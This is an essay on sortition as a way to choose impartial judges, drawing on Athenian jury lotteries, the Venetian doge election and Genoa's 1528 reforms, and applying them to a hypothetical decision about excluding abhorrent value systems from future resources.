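# Sortition and the random selection of judges as a route to impartial decisions

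## Which kinds of partiality a lottery among judges can remove

Sortition is the choice of people for a public task by lot. Classical Athens filled most of its offices this way, the city republics of medieval and Renaissance Italy combined lots with voting, and courts in the English-speaking world still draw juries at random. Elections replaced sortition in most other areas of politics. Interest in it has revived over the past few decades, and in December 2012 Ireland opened a constitutional convention in which randomly selected citizens sat beside elected politicians. The *pool* is everyone who could be selected, and the *panel* is the group drawn from it to hear the matter and decide or advise.

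Such a panel could conceivably be given a far larger job than any of these. Suppose advanced AI lets people alive now settle, more or less permanently, who controls resources very distant in space and time. They could give a share to each *value system*, meaning a body of beliefs about what is good or permitted, together with those who hold it. Someone would then have to decide whether any value system gets nothing, such as one that considers slavery good or one that wants to create sentient beings in order to punish them. A ruling that a value system is too abhorrent to receive a share is an *exclusion decision*.

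In an ordinary lawsuit, the court can look for a judge unconnected with either side, but no such judge exists for a dispute about what is good or abhorrent, because anyone competent to decide it already has beliefs about what is good. Governments and their voters have views on these questions. An AI developer has staff, customers and a creed of its own, and an AI arbiter (an AI system that judges between rival claims) gets its values from choices somebody made in building it. A philosopher with a worked-out theory of the abhorrent is a party to the dispute because of that theory. A lottery cannot produce a neutral judge, but it might stop any of the rival parties from choosing the judge. How much that is worth depends on where partiality comes from.

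### Drawing the judges or drawing the outcome

A lottery could pick either the people who decide or the decision itself. Picking the decision might mean drawing one of two slips of paper marked "admit" and "exclude". A subtler version is lottery voting, in which everyone votes and one ballot, drawn at random, settles the matter. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, uses lottery voting to argue that political equality and majority rule are separate ideas. Lottery voting also gives voters no reason to vote for anything but their first choice. Its drawback for exclusion decisions is that a sect with 2% of the votes would have a 2% chance of ruling alone, and could then exclude everybody else.

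Advocates of sortition nearly always want to select people at random. In *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution*, the report of a workshop in Dublin, Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone (2013) knew of none who would select policies that way. When a lottery picks only the judges, the judges still reach their decisions by reasoning. The report warns that it would be a fallacy of composition to call the whole process unreasoned because one stage excludes reasons. It adds that keeping special interests out of the selection may leave the people selected freer to think.

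### Four sources of partiality

*Selector bias* comes from whoever picks the judge, as when a landlord writes a lease that makes his brother-in-law the arbitrator of any dispute over the deposit. *Personal stake* is the judge's own interest in the result, like that of a councillor voting on a bypass that would run past her garden. *Outside influence* covers bribes, threats, lobbying and slanted information from third parties. A builder exerts it when he keeps taking the building inspector to lunch. *Shared bias* is a prejudice common in the pool of potential judges. In a village that distrusts newcomers, any dozen residents who hear a newcomer's noise complaint will start out against him, though nobody has bribed them and none of them lives within earshot.

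Two properties of a fair draw determine how it affects each of these kinds of partiality. Parker (2011), in *Randomness and Legitimacy in Selecting Democratic Representatives*, argues that lotteries with equal chances are impartial between the candidates and that nobody can know the result in advance. A selection method can have one property without the other. A loaded die is unpredictable but favours one side, while an alphabetical rota favours nobody but anyone can read it months ahead.

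A lottery removes selector bias by giving everyone in the pool an equal chance of serving. The landlord's brother-in-law is no more likely to be chosen than anyone else, and there is no appointing official to pressure. Bagg (2024) argues in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* that the wealthy and powerful can pressure an appointer or shape an election, and that only random selection removes this influence completely. They could still try to rig the lottery, but Bagg points out that such a simple and public procedure is hard to rig. The greater worry is that whoever sets the criteria for the pool can reintroduce the bias that the draw removes. As Parker notes, any characteristics considered relevant are used to decide who belongs to the pool, before the draw begins.

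A lottery protects against bribery before the draw because no one can predict who will be chosen. Suppose a panel of 100 is drawn from a pool of 10,000. A faction that already knows who is on the panel must bribe 51 people to secure a majority. If it bribes 51 people before the draw, an average of about 0.5 of them will end up on the panel. To expect 51 bribed members, it would have to bribe about 5,100 people, which is expensive and very hard to keep secret.

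Once the names are out, a briber again needs only 51 bribes. Peter Stone, one of the workshop's three organisers, concedes in *The Luck of the Draw* (2011) that the protection "does not last once the officials are identified and reachable", as quoted in a review on the blog *Equality by Lot*. The reviewer thinks panel members may then be easier to corrupt than politicians, since no manifesto, party or hope of re-election restrains them, and would limit them to voting in secret. Bagg leans the other way. A company can reward a career official with a well-paid job years later, which is hard to police, but it has only cruder tools, such as cash and threats, to use on a citizen who serves for a few days. Bagg is probably right about a panel that spends a week on a defence contract. The reviewer's worry looks stronger for an exclusion decision, where the prize might be a large part of the future.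 Delannoi and colleagues would have members take office immediately, under sequestration or with controlled access, which seems like a minimum.

A lottery does not remove the personal stakes of the people it selects. Sortition does prevent interested people from crowding onto the panel, because someone who wants a seat for selfish reasons is no more likely to get one than anyone else. But Delannoi and colleagues accept that sortition can do nothing if most of the pool wants office for such reasons. Criminal juries rarely meet this problem, since few people in a city stand to gain from a verdict on whether a stranger robbed a shop. These juries are impartial because the pool is indifferent, and the lottery only preserves that indifference. An exclusion decision has no indifferent pool. If ten value systems hold equal shares and a panel excludes one, each of the others goes from 10% to about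 11%, so every member who votes to exclude a rival is also voting to increase their own system's share.

Shared bias also survives, since a random sample reproduces it, within sampling error. Delannoi and colleagues write that sortition can do little if a majority or even a large minority has despicable preferences, though they doubt that any other democratic process does much better. Changing the pool can exchange one shared bias for another. According to Bagg, career officials have blind spots in common: they tend to be more sensitive to expert opinion and to the partisan stakes of a question, and more attached to their political identities. Drawing from the whole population avoids those habits but brings in the population's own. Whether that is an improvement depends on the question, since a public that sees through a fashionable expert error may also despise a harmless sect.

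### Stone's lottery principle and its price

Stone explains all this with a single idea, which he calls the lottery principle: lotteries make sense to the extent that it is "important that reasons be kept out of decision-making". He calls the benefit the "sanitizing effect". Adrian Vermeule (2012) quotes the principle and criticizes it in detail in a review of *The Luck of the Draw*.

A lottery excludes good reasons for choosing a judge along with bad ones. It ignores that a candidate is the minister's cousin, but also that she is patient, well read and known for changing her mind when the evidence changes. Anyone deciding whether to use a lottery therefore has to compare the damage that bad reasons would do if somebody chose the judges with the improvement that good reasons would bring if somebody chose them well. A lottery is the better method when the damage is larger. Vermeule agrees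 that these are the right considerations, but adds that they don't favor either method in general, so each case has to be examined.

Stone discusses cases in which reasons run out, such as two equally deserving claimants for one indivisible good, and cases in which the risk of bad reasons justifies a precaution. Vermeule thinks Stone missed a third kind, in which people cannot agree on what counts as a good reason. Parties who each want a different criterion may then settle on a lottery as everyone's second choice. This fits the exclusion problem better than the precautionary argument does, because a theologian and a utilitarian will not agree on what qualifies a person to judge abhorrent doctrines, and each may see the other's ideal judge as a disaster. Still, a lottery is a natural second choice only for parties who doubt they can get their first. A state or company that expects to control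 the appointments has little reason to settle for a lottery, and a small group that the rest of the pool detests may not want one either.

At the Dublin workshop, the political theorist Hubertus Buchstein questioned whether any general theory of lotteries is plausible. Stone's account, which explains the value of lotteries by a single property, still seems adequate for choosing judges, where the fear is that someone will choose them for bad reasons.

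### The blind break and the impartial guardian

Oliver Dowlen reached a similar view from history. He came to the subject through a 1994 proposal to have randomly selected citizens monitor the secret services for human rights abuses. Its proposer thought it self-evident that sortition works against factions. Dowlen did not, and wrote a doctoral thesis to examine the question. The resulting book, *The Political Potential of Sortition* (Dowlen, 2008), identifies the defining feature of every lottery as a "blind break", a zone at the centre of the procedure that deliberately shuts out rational activity. People still reason before the break, when they decide who is in the pool, how many names to draw and what the job will be, and after it, when they seat the panel, brief it and act on its findings.

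On this view, a lottery protects one step in a longer process, the choice of judge. In *Sorting Out Sortition*, Dowlen (2009) holds that the main political value of lotteries is to protect public selection from people who would bend it to private or partisan ends. He treats other benefits, such as wider participation, as secondary. *A theory of sortition, part 1 of 2* (2013), a post on *Equality by Lot*, objects that this is an "exceedingly narrow function" that could leave political elites with a great deal of power. It may be too narrow as a programme for reforming democracy, but rival parties who cannot agree on a judge have a narrower problem, and a protected selection is a large part of what they need.

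In their joint report, Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone list eight benefits that proponents claim for sortition. They argue that it contributes most when it selects citizens as impartial guardians of the political system, who might write and enforce ethics rules for legislators but would not make policy. One reason is that guardians must owe their places to no one. Another is that a voter has little incentive to study, having almost no influence on an election, while a citizen on a panel has every incentive, provided an amateur can learn the job in a short time. They present the report as a discussion document that does not represent a common position among them, so the claim is best taken as a considered suggestion.

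It also requires guardians to act for the general interest, which no lottery can guarantee. In a chamber that mirrors the population, one would expect members to act, in some sense, for themselves and people like them. Both groups are drawn in the same way, so any difference in their behaviour has to come from the task, the rules and their own sense of their role.

### Where the principle favours a lot, and where it does not

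The principle applies most strongly to the redrawing of electoral districts. Party officials, sitting legislators and their consultants know the most about electoral maps, but nearly all of them have a reason to prefer some maps to others. The bad reasons for choosing particular people to decide are powerful. The main good reason is their expertise, but a randomly selected panel can get expertise from others. Delannoi and colleagues suggest that such a panel could commission several plans and adopt the most attractive. Choosing the panel by lot therefore loses little of value and prevents the parties from controlling who decides.

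A lottery is a poor way to choose military commanders. Parker recounts that Athens drew roughly 600 magistrates by lot but elected about 100 whose work needed special skill, including generals and financial officials. Generals need to have the skill themselves, because a battle leaves no time to commission rival plans and compare them. Candidates also differ enormously in ability, and their records give voters some evidence of it. Factional appointments would be bad for the city, but a commander picked at random from the citizens would usually be worse.

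Random selection is harder to apply to legislation. Bagg accepts that ordinary people can handle complex questions, but thinks they would need years of training to become competent across the whole range of lawmaking, and that their trainers would gain much of the influence that random selection had denied to the people who would otherwise choose the members. He would give citizens narrower tasks that they can learn in days, such as judging whether a particular official decision favoured a private interest.

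An exclusion decision resembles Bagg's narrow tasks in form because the answer is yes or no and witnesses can supply the history and the doctrine. Since nobody agrees on who the experts in abhorrence are, choosing judges at random also gives up less expertise than choosing generals at random would. On Stone's comparison, this is a fair case for choosing the judges by lot. But Bagg's panels use criteria that someone has defined in advance. There is no agreed definition of "too abhorrent", and whoever wrote one for the panel would have made much of the decision before the draw.

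## How Athens drew its jurors

In the fourth century BC, Athenian courts chose their juries on the morning of the trial, using several lotteries in a row. Most of the evidence comes from Aristotle's *Athenian Constitution*, which one of his pupils may have written and which describes the courts of about 330 BC. Private suits worth up to 1,000 drachmas went to 201 jurors and larger ones to 401, and some public cases had 1,000 or more jurors.

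Athens chose its jurors through two lotteries. Once a year, the city drew 6,000 potential jurors from the men who volunteered. According to a leaflet by IRAA, the French research institute for ancient architecture, a second lottery selected jurors from the 6,000 each day the courts sat, an estimated 200 days a year. Jurors had to be over thirty, owe the state nothing and have full civil rights. Anyone who served without qualifying faced trial before other jurors, who also set the penalty.

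Each juror owned a ticket bearing his name, his father's name and his deme, the village or city district where he was a registered citizen. Aristotle describes boxwood tickets, but archaeologists have found many bronze ones, some with traces of several owners. According to Demont (2010), in *Allotment and Democracy in Ancient Greece*, the name of Diodoros of Phrearrhioi covers that of Phainippos of Oe, a man from a different tribe, on one ticket, so it had probably gone back to a central office in between.

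Athens had ten tribes, which a reform of 508/507 BC had assembled from demes (local districts) in the city, on the coast and inland. Each juror's ticket showed one of the first ten letters of the Greek alphabet, alpha to kappa, which divided the jurors of each tribe into ten sections of roughly equal size.

### One tribe's draw

Suppose the city needs 2,000 jurors for four courts of 500 (ignoring the one extra juror in each), and each tribe supplies 200. One morning 300 men from one tribe, 30 from each section, arrive at their tribe's entrance.

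Every man drops his ticket into the chest marked with his section's letter. An attendant shakes the ten chests, and the archon, one of the city's chief magistrates, draws one ticket from each. The owner of each drawn ticket becomes his section's ticket-hanger and slots the section's tickets into a column of the allotment machine, or *kleroterion*, an upright slab with rows of slots cut into its face. A tribe has two machines with five columns each, so one can take sections alpha to epsilon and the other zeta to kappa. With 30 tickets in every column, each machine holds 30 rows of five.

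A tube runs down the side of the machine, and the archon pours 30 dice into it. He needs 100 men from this machine, or 20 rows of five, so 20 of the dice are white and 10 are black. The dice come out at the bottom one at a time, and each decides one row, starting from the top. If the die is white, all five men in the row serve, and if it is black, they all go home. The tribe's other machine supplies the remaining 100 jurors.

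Each man in the pool has a *selection probability*, or chance of ending up on the panel, of 20/30, or two thirds. (This ignores the ticket-hangers, who served automatically.) But the men in a row are selected or rejected together. If one of them serves, the other four certainly do, while a man in any other row has a chance of 19/29, or about 66%. Whoever arranges the tickets can therefore group men together, but he can't make any of them more likely to serve. Aristotle explains that the Athenians chose the ticket-hanger by lot because a permanent one might tamper with the results.

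The 200 chosen men still don't know which case they will hear. Each draws a counter marked with the letter of a court. In this example, the vase holds 50 counters for each of the four courts, which are lettered from lambda onwards. He shows the letter to the archon, who throws his ticket into the chest for that court. An attendant gives him a staff that matches the colour of the lintel over the court's entrance, so a man who enters the wrong court is easy to spot. His ticket goes to his assigned court, where officials use it to call him up for his fee.

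Another lottery assigned the presiding magistrates to courts. Officials put dice with the courts' colours into one box and dice with the magistrates' names into another, and Aristotle writes that the first name drawn went with the first colour drawn. Lots also picked the jurors who ran the water clock that timed the speeches and those who counted the votes. The trials began as soon as the draws were over.

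### What the columns stood for

In many popular accounts, each column of the machine stands for a tribe. Greek Reporter's *The 2,500-Year-Old Machine That Helped Ancient Greeks Fight Corruption* is one example, and Demont makes the same claim about choosing judges and Council members. In a caption from CNRS Images (2017), the columns stand for social classes instead.

In Aristotle's account of the courts, each tribe had its own draw for jurors. He counts twenty places for the draw, two for each tribe, with five columns in each. The ticket-hanger put the tickets from his chest in the column with the same letter, so a tribe's ten columns held its ten sections. Each white die therefore picked men from different sections of one tribe, whereas it would have picked one man from every tribe if the columns had stood for tribes. Any balance between the tribes came from running a separate draw for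 each.

The mistaken version may correctly describe a different machine. Papazarkadas's *Courts, Magistrates and Allotment Procedures* discusses one with 300 slots in six columns, which the Athenians took out of use in 164/3 BC. If it was one of a matching pair, the two machines had twelve columns in total, which would match the twelve tribes Athens had for parts of that period. Such a pair would have suited a draw for the Council, in which every tribe had seats.

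That slab is one of a group of finds that showed what a kleroterion was. In 1937 the archaeologist Sterling Dow realised that the word meant the slab itself, not a room for drawing lots, as translators had thought. He worked this out from decrees carved on the backs of old slabs, which included an order to inscribe the text on a stone kleroterion.

No surviving machine is known to have stood in the courts that Aristotle describes. Most of those found in Athens are Hellenistic, from the centuries after Alexander the Great, and Papazarkadas accepts a firm date for only one, 162/1 BC, almost 170 years after Aristotle's account. A fragment excavated in the Plaka district in 2003 carries the name of Habron, a treasurer in charge of court fees, as do three others. Stephen Tracy, a specialist in Athenian lettering, had dated Habron's machines to about 180 BC. Papazarkadas prefers the 160s, when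 Athens had regained the trading island of Delos and probably had more lawsuits to settle. Either date is long after Aristotle's account. A decree from the intervening period, dated 284/3 BC, honours a man who had supervised the court lotteries justly, but it doesn't show how many columns his machines had.

The device that released the dice is also lost, so researchers have had to guess at its design. IRAA's team tested designs on cardboard models, then on a robot-carved replica and finally on a marble one made by a sculptor. Equality by Lot's *The French School of Athens builds a kleroterion* (2025) relays a Kathimerini report that the marble version is 1.2 metres tall and weighs about 300 kilos. École française d'Athènes (2025) reports that the trial on the Agora, the city's ancient square, took place in autumn 2024. The plan was to draw 25 jurors from 150 volunteers, which takes 30 rows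 and five white cubes. One aim of the project was to learn how long a draw took, which no ancient source records.

### From fixed courts to a morning draw

The Athenians adopted this procedure after simpler ones had failed. In Aristophanes' comedy *Wasps*, from the 420s BC, the chorus is a group of elderly jurors who fought together and now go to court together. Carawan (2015), in *Praxagora's Court Reform and the Kleroteria*, infers that jurors at that time belonged to a particular court for a long time. Anyone with a case there could find out who would judge it.

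According to ancient tradition, Anytus was the first man to bribe an Athenian jury. He was a general, tried after Athens lost the fortress of Pylos in about 409 BC, and he supposedly bribed the jurors to acquit him. A decade later he was one of the accusers of Socrates. The story may be gossip, since Greek writers liked to name the first person to commit a particular wrong. But bribery would have been much easier with fixed courts, where a defendant could secure a majority by bribing 251 of 500 known jurors. If the jurors were drawn that morning from all 6,000, he would have had to bribe about 3,000.

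Carawan thinks that by the time of Aristophanes' late comedies, from 392 to 388 BC, Athens had an intermediate system. An annual draw in local centres gave each juror a section letter, and on each court day a lottery in the Agora matched letters with courts. Nobody could tell far ahead which court a section would get, but the whole section still served together.

Jurors soon found a way around this. A slave in Aristophanes' *Wealth* jokes that the men who judge most often are eager to be enrolled under many letters. A juror with several tickets could present whichever letter had come up that day, so he got more paid work and had a better chance of reaching a case in which somebody was offering bribes. Carawan believes that the remedy was to move the machines to the Agora and make each man enter the draw there with his proper section. In about 370 BC, the comic poet Euboulos wrote a riddle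 about the new machine, describing it as a statue with a hole bored through it from head to foot that gives birth to men one at a time from its backside.

Carawan reconstructed much of this sequence from jokes, and the dates of the intermediate steps could easily be wrong. The direction of change is more certain, because Aristotle describes a system in which individual jurors learned which court they would serve in only minutes before they entered it.

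Athens had similar trouble with the lotteries for public office. It once divided some offices among the demes, but Aristotle says the demes sold them, so the city began drawing these officials from whole tribes. Demont counts 139 demes and at least 30,000 male citizens, or a little over 200 men in an average deme. With so few men, neighbours could presumably agree on the winner before the draw. The demes nevertheless kept the draws for the Council and the dockyard guards.

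### Whether the layers were redundant

Carawan remarks that the successive rounds of chance seem redundant, and the example above supports him. The archon could have put 300 counters in one vase, 50 for each of the four courts and 100 blanks. Each man would have drawn one, so a single lottery would have chosen the jurors and assigned their courts. It would also have broken the link between men in the same row. The machines did not obviously save much work either. They replaced 300 draws with 60 dice and 200 counters, after ten men had hung up 300 tickets.

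The Athenians split the job among separate lotteries, and each prevented a different abuse. The dice decided who served and who went home, which would otherwise have depended on an official or on who arrived first. This kept a biased official from choosing the jurors, and because it happened on the day, it also prevented bribery in advance. The counters that assigned jurors to courts stopped them from choosing a court where they might have had a friend on trial or a bribe waiting. Aristotle gives a second reason for the counters, that nobody should be able to gather jurors of his choice in one court. The draw for magistrates kept the presiding official from picking his case.

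The counters also offset most of the harm from selecting men by row. If five friends from different sections managed to get their tickets into one row and a white die came out for it, all five would serve, but the chance that they would all draw the same court was about 1 in 300. The coloured staves and the tickets in the chests only enforced the result of the draw with counters.

Dow also found the rows of five odd because the Athenians could have used ten columns and halved the number of dice if they cared more about saving time than about treating each man separately. Carawan grants Victor Bers's point that symbolism mattered, but proposes that the section letters were meant to balance regions. Aristotle never explains how a man got his letter, and Dow assumed that it was random. Carawan thinks the letters were assigned by deme, so that a row of five would include at least one man from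 each of the tribe's three regions. His best evidence is a speech of 348 BC, whose speaker assumes that two brothers with the same name and deme would have identical tickets.

If Carawan is right, the rows also limited shared bias, since a white die could not select five men who all came from the coast. The proposal is plausible but rests on little evidence, and it explains the rows better than the number of lotteries. Distrust is a simpler explanation for that number. The city had learned that jurors and demes would cheat, and each time it seems to have added a safeguard without redesigning the rest of the system.

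### What the draw could not fix

Bribery was still possible once the jurors had taken their seats, but there was very little time for it. The ballot also made it a poor investment, because a briber could not check whether the men he had paid had kept their word. As soon as the speeches ended, each juror received two bronze discs, one for the prosecution and one for the defence. Each disc had a short peg through the middle, hollow on one disc and solid on the other. By covering the ends of the pegs with his fingers, a juror could drop one disc into the urn that counted and the other into a second urn without showing which was which. Attendants then emptied the first urn onto a board with holes, where, as Aristotle describes, everyone could see the totals.

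Jurors voted after hearing each side's speeches, with no time for formal discussion. The main protection against slanted speeches that Aristotle mentions is an oath by private litigants to keep to the point. He describes no stage at which a litigant could object to a juror. The Athenians relied on large juries to limit the effect of personal stakes. A man with 12 relatives among the 6,000 could expect to find one of them in a court of 500, where one vote would rarely change the verdict.

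A large jury did not protect against a bias that most of its members shared, and the pool of jurors did not represent even the citizens as a whole. Its members had volunteered, for a fee of three obols a day, half of what an ordinary meeting of the Assembly paid. Demont infers from *Wasps* that many old men served because they needed the money or could not stay away. A comedy is weak evidence about who the jurors were, but low pay and voluntary service would tend to attract people who had spare time and enjoyed judging.

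The city also kept women, enslaved people and foreigners out of the jury pool, although its courts could decide their fate. For example, a resident alien could be prosecuted for failing to have a citizen as his patron. Aristotle lists this charge among those the magistrate for aliens handled. The lotteries could keep the prosecutor's friends from packing the court, but every juror would still have been a citizen.

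## Lots combined with votes or vetting in Venice, Switzerland and Italy

Venice alternated draws with votes, whereas in Athens nobody chose among the men the lottery machines had picked. To elect a doge, the head of state, who served for life, the Venetians drew a few nobles by lot, had them elect a larger group, drew a few members of that group, and repeated this until 41 electors made the final choice. In other systems, experts vet the candidates before a draw. Both arrangements let people favor candidates for good reasons, but risk letting them do so for bad ones too.

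### The ten rounds of the doge's election

Molinari (2019), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, traces the procedure through almost a century of trial and error. After the assassination of Doge Vitale II Michiel in 1172, the Venetians took the vote away from the popular assembly. The Great Council, an assembly of male oligarchs, appointed eleven electors to vote instead. From 1178 the council named four men, who chose forty electors, each of whom needed the approval of three of the four. In 1229 the forty tied, so the Venetians settled that election by lot and added a forty-first elector. They introduced the alternating lotteries in 1268, and the rules then stayed almost the same until the republic fell in 1797.

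| Round | Who acts | Method | Result | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Great Council members aged 30 or over | Lot | 30 men | – |
| 2 | The 30 | Lot | 9 men | – |
| 3 | The 9 | Vote | 40 men | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | The 40 | Lot | 12 men | – |
| 5 | The 12 | Vote | 25 men | 9 of 12 |
| 6 | The 25 | Lot | 9 men | – |
| 7 | The 9 | Vote | 45 men | 7 of 9 |
| 8 | The 45 | Lot | 11 men | – |
| 9 | The 11 | Vote | 41 men | 9 of 11 |
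| 10 | The 41 | Vote | The doge | 25 of 41 |

No family could have two members in the same group, and a nominee's relatives could not vote on him. In the voting rounds, each man voted to approve or reject each nominee, and could approve as many as he liked.

The thresholds in the middle rounds are all three quarters of the group, rounded up. Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, seem to have been the first to notice this. They point out that this means that in groups of these sizes, even four smaller factions acting together cannot reach the threshold without the largest one.

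The final threshold, 25 of 41, was lower, at about 61%. Coggins and Perali (1998), in *64% Majority Rule in Ducal Venice*, found that it agrees with a modern formula for a majority large enough to produce a unique winner and prevent voting cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They credit the rule with part of Venice's long stability. However, the formula holds only under certain assumptions about voters' preferences, and no thirteenth-century Venetian could have derived it. Mowbray and Gollmann suggest that the threshold may instead have been meant to stop the city's founding families from electing a doge on their own. Tradition counted 24 such families, so with one seat per family they would always fall at least one vote short.

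### What a minority of 30% could expect

The Venetian nobility had two main factions, the Longhi, or old houses, and the Curti, or new ones, which often fought over the dogeship. Both mathematical studies therefore assume two blocs whose members never change sides. In Mowbray and Gollmann's version, a bloc with enough members to meet the threshold fills the next group with its own people. If neither bloc has enough, they negotiate and divide the next group's seats roughly in proportion to their strength in the current one.

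On these assumptions the first nine men matter more than anyone who comes after them. If seven of them belong to one bloc, they can choose forty men from that bloc, so the twelve drawn from the forty also belong to it, and so on to the end. (The bloc needs at least 43 members for this, or it runs out of people.)

Suppose 30% of the council belongs to a minority. Treating the nine draws as independent, which is nearly right for a council of several hundred, the chance that at least three of the nine come from the minority is

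1 − (0.7⁹ + 9 × 0.3 × 0.7⁸ + 36 × 0.3² × 0.7⁷) ≈ 1 − (0.040 + 0.156 + 0.267) ≈ 0.54.

Three members are enough to block, because the other six cannot reach seven approvals. The chance that the minority gets at least seven members, and so controls everything that follows, is

36 × 0.3⁷ × 0.7² + 9 × 0.3⁸ × 0.7 + 0.3⁹ ≈ 0.004.

So the majority can dictate the result in about 46% of elections, the minority almost never can, and in the remaining 53% the two sides have to bargain. Mowbray and Gollmann calculate that, with the 480 council members of 1268, bargaining becomes more likely than not once the minority has 138 members, or about 29%.

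They also calculate how often the minority's candidate wins, depending on how many of the first nine men belong to the minority. He wins about 20% of the time with three, 39% with four, 61% with five and 80% with six. When these figures are weighted by the chance of each split, the candidate of a 30% minority becomes doge in about 19% of elections. If the nine had elected the doge themselves by majority vote, the figure would have been 10%.

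Molinari simplifies the procedure to one draw and one vote, which makes the effect of each easier to see. She assumes that when neither faction reaches the threshold, each wins with a probability equal to its share of the panel. She proves that a minority's chance of winning never exceeds its share of the whole assembly, and that this chance rises with the threshold. For a 30% minority and a panel of nine, her formula gives a 10% chance under simple majority, 22% if seven votes are needed and 30% under unanimity.

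Much of this gain comes from the assumption about deadlock. A faction with three votes out of nine might get its candidate elected a third of the time, or settle for a few minor posts. In an earlier draft with the same title, Molinari (2018) also warns that forcing rivals to bargain helps only if they can do it without violence. Venetian nobles apparently could, since no election of a doge ever stalled.

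The procedure may also have rewarded broad alliances. Mowbray and Gollmann imagine a doge who divides a fixed reward among his supporters. Under simple majority rule, the most profitable faction to join has just over half the votes, since extra members only reduce each person's share. Under the Venetian rules, that faction has 357 of the 480 votes, about three quarters, because each additional supporter still makes victory more likely. Laws strictly limited what a doge could hand out, so this incentive was probably weaker in practice.

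### Bribing the council, the nine or the boy

Mowbray and Gollmann compare the Venetian procedure with a simple majority vote and with a single ballot drawn at random, assuming a large council in which the uncorrupted voters do whatever hurts a briber most. Their formula implies that under the Venetian procedure, the briber must corrupt about 23% of the council before the first draw for a 10% chance of success and about 77% for a 90% chance. With one random ballot, he would need 10% and 90%. In a majority vote, he would have no chance with half the council or less and would be certain to succeed with one vote more than half.

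The Venetian system was therefore easier to bribe than majority voting for someone who would accept a small chance of success, but harder for someone who wanted to be sure. That seems like a good trade for a city that mainly feared one family taking over permanently. Molinari adds that a sharp threshold makes the last few bribes extremely valuable, while under a lottery the chance of success rises more gradually with each bribe.

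These figures only cover bribes paid before the draw. Once the first nine names were known, a rich candidate with enough supporters in the council could have secured the dogeship by bribing seven men. To guard against this, the Venetians locked the electors in a wing of the ducal palace, boarded over the windows, installed beds and a kitchen, and treated campaigning as a crime against the state. According to Molinari, the first nine rounds took three days on average. The last round could take much longer, and in 1618 the electors needed 30 days to choose Nicolò Donà. Some intrigue still occurred, but serious scandals were rare and mostly date from the republic's decline.

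Isolation could not prevent scheming among the electors themselves. In 1423, Francesco Foscari's approvals from the 41 electors rose from 17 in the ninth ballot to 26 in the tenth. Allegedly, his supporters had been voting for a candidate nobody wanted, which persuaded others to back Foscari as the lesser evil, and then switched to him together. The electors probably still voted on candidates one at a time then. The Venetians later had them vote on all the candidates at once, which removed the reason for such tricks.

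The person drawing the lots was another weak point. At first an oligarch drew them, but from 1328 a boy, the *balotino*, did. On election day the youngest member of the inner council of state prayed at St Mark's and then picked the first boy he saw. Mowbray and Gollmann point out that everyone knew the time and place, so a faction could have trained a boy to cheat and sent him across the square at the right moment. Mowbray and Gollmann would have chosen the place at the last minute and let the nobles object to a boy who seemed biased.

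Venice filled most other offices by combining lots and votes in a different order. Rando (2017), in *Voces, texerae, manus*, describes the rules of 1350. Two rounds of lots picked members of the Great Council for between two and four committees of nine. Within each committee, another lot settled who could nominate first, and a nominee needed the support of two thirds of the committee. The whole council then voted by secret ballot on the committees' nominees. Lots thus determined who could nominate, but the final choice was made by a large electorate whose members candidates knew and could canvass in advance. The historian Donald Queller thought this canvassing, called *broglio*, was widespread and sordid. Rando finds his approach moralizing, but she reports that in 1319 the Great Council criticized the way it chose the electors of its own members, because men demeaned themselves to be picked.

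*Why lot* (2017) infers from the use of lots at different stages that their real purpose was to fight factions. That is probably right, but the complaints about *broglio* suggest that people who wanted to influence the result turned to a stage without lots.

### Rounds that mainly reassured onlookers

Three of the ten rounds used to elect the doge, and the changing group sizes, hardly affected a candidate's chance of winning, at least with two stable blocs. Mowbray and Gollmann designed a seven-round version in which nine men drawn by lot elect 45, the 45 are cut to nine by lot, and the cycle repeats until a third group of 45 elects the doge. For every size of faction, a candidate's chance of winning under this version differs from the original by less than 0.001.

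The extra round that reduced 30 names to nine may have had a practical purpose. The 30 were drawn from an urn of 480 balls, which are hard to mix properly, and a second draw from a well-mixed urn of 30 would have corrected for this. Mowbray and Gollmann call the other extra rounds "security theatre", the security expert Bruce Schneier's term for public measures that do not improve security but convince people that somebody takes it seriously. The term is usually an insult, but they think the theatre did some good in Venice. The nobles spent days showing one another that they took the choice seriously and would obey the winner, and foreign trading partners could see that the city was stable.

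This is a guess about motives and would be hard to test. The length of the procedure could also have other explanations. Nobody in the model can change his mind, but real nobles could use the time between rounds to form alliances around a second choice. Mowbray and Gollmann tried to capture some of this in a simulation where every noble had a random list of ten favourites and each group picked the members whose tastes were closest to its own. In each of three such experiments, one candidate won 2,000 to 2,500 of the 10,000 elections, although he had started only slightly ahead of the others. Going from six rounds to eight helped the favourites considerably, but going to ten or twelve added little.

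It is hard to tell from the record how much the lots contributed to Venice's five centuries of stable government, because so much else about Venice was unusual. The dogeship passed from father to son six times before 1268 and never afterwards, but these successions had already stopped in the eleventh century, when the Venetians abolished the doge's right to appoint a co-regent. The lots also worked within a very small circle. Of the 75 doges elected under the 1268 rules, 70 came from families that had a seat on the Great Council in 1297.

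### Genoa's equal shares

Genoa tried something similar, with worse results. In 1528, after a revolt led by the admiral Andrea Doria, the city rewrote its constitution to end the feud between its old noble families and the *popolari*, who had come to power later. The city had previously split most offices equally between the two groups. The reformers abolished both names, registered both groups as noble and distributed the families among 28 clans (*alberghi*), each with an equal share of seats. People still distinguished between old and new nobles.

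The Great Council's 400 members were chosen by lot for one-year terms, with 14 or 15 men from each clan. Electing the doge, who now served for only two years, took several more steps. Senior officials who were ineligible for the post nominated men from every clan, and a lot reduced the nominees to 28. Those 28 joined the officials in voting for four possible candidates and for another 28 men. A second lot cut the 56 men to 28, who helped to choose a final shortlist of four. The Great Council then elected one of the four by simple majority.

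Molinari (2023), in *Much ado about nothing*, simulated these elections using the registers of 1528. The April register lists 952 old nobles (47%) and 1,080 new ones (53%). Assuming that each faction voted as a bloc, she estimates that the new nobles had a 95% to 99.9% chance of a majority in the Great Council. They had at least a 91% chance of holding all eight governorships, the seats beside the doge in the senate. They could also almost certainly keep an old noble from becoming doge if they agreed on a candidate.

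The main cause was the size of the draw. The 400 members were about a fifth of the nobility, so the council closely resembled the nobility as a whole, and simple majority rule then gave every appointment to the slightly larger side. If the Genoese had drawn nine men instead, the old nobles would have had a majority among them about 43% of the time. With a Venetian threshold of seven votes, neither side could have acted alone in about four draws out of five. (A later section deals with samples and thresholds in general.)

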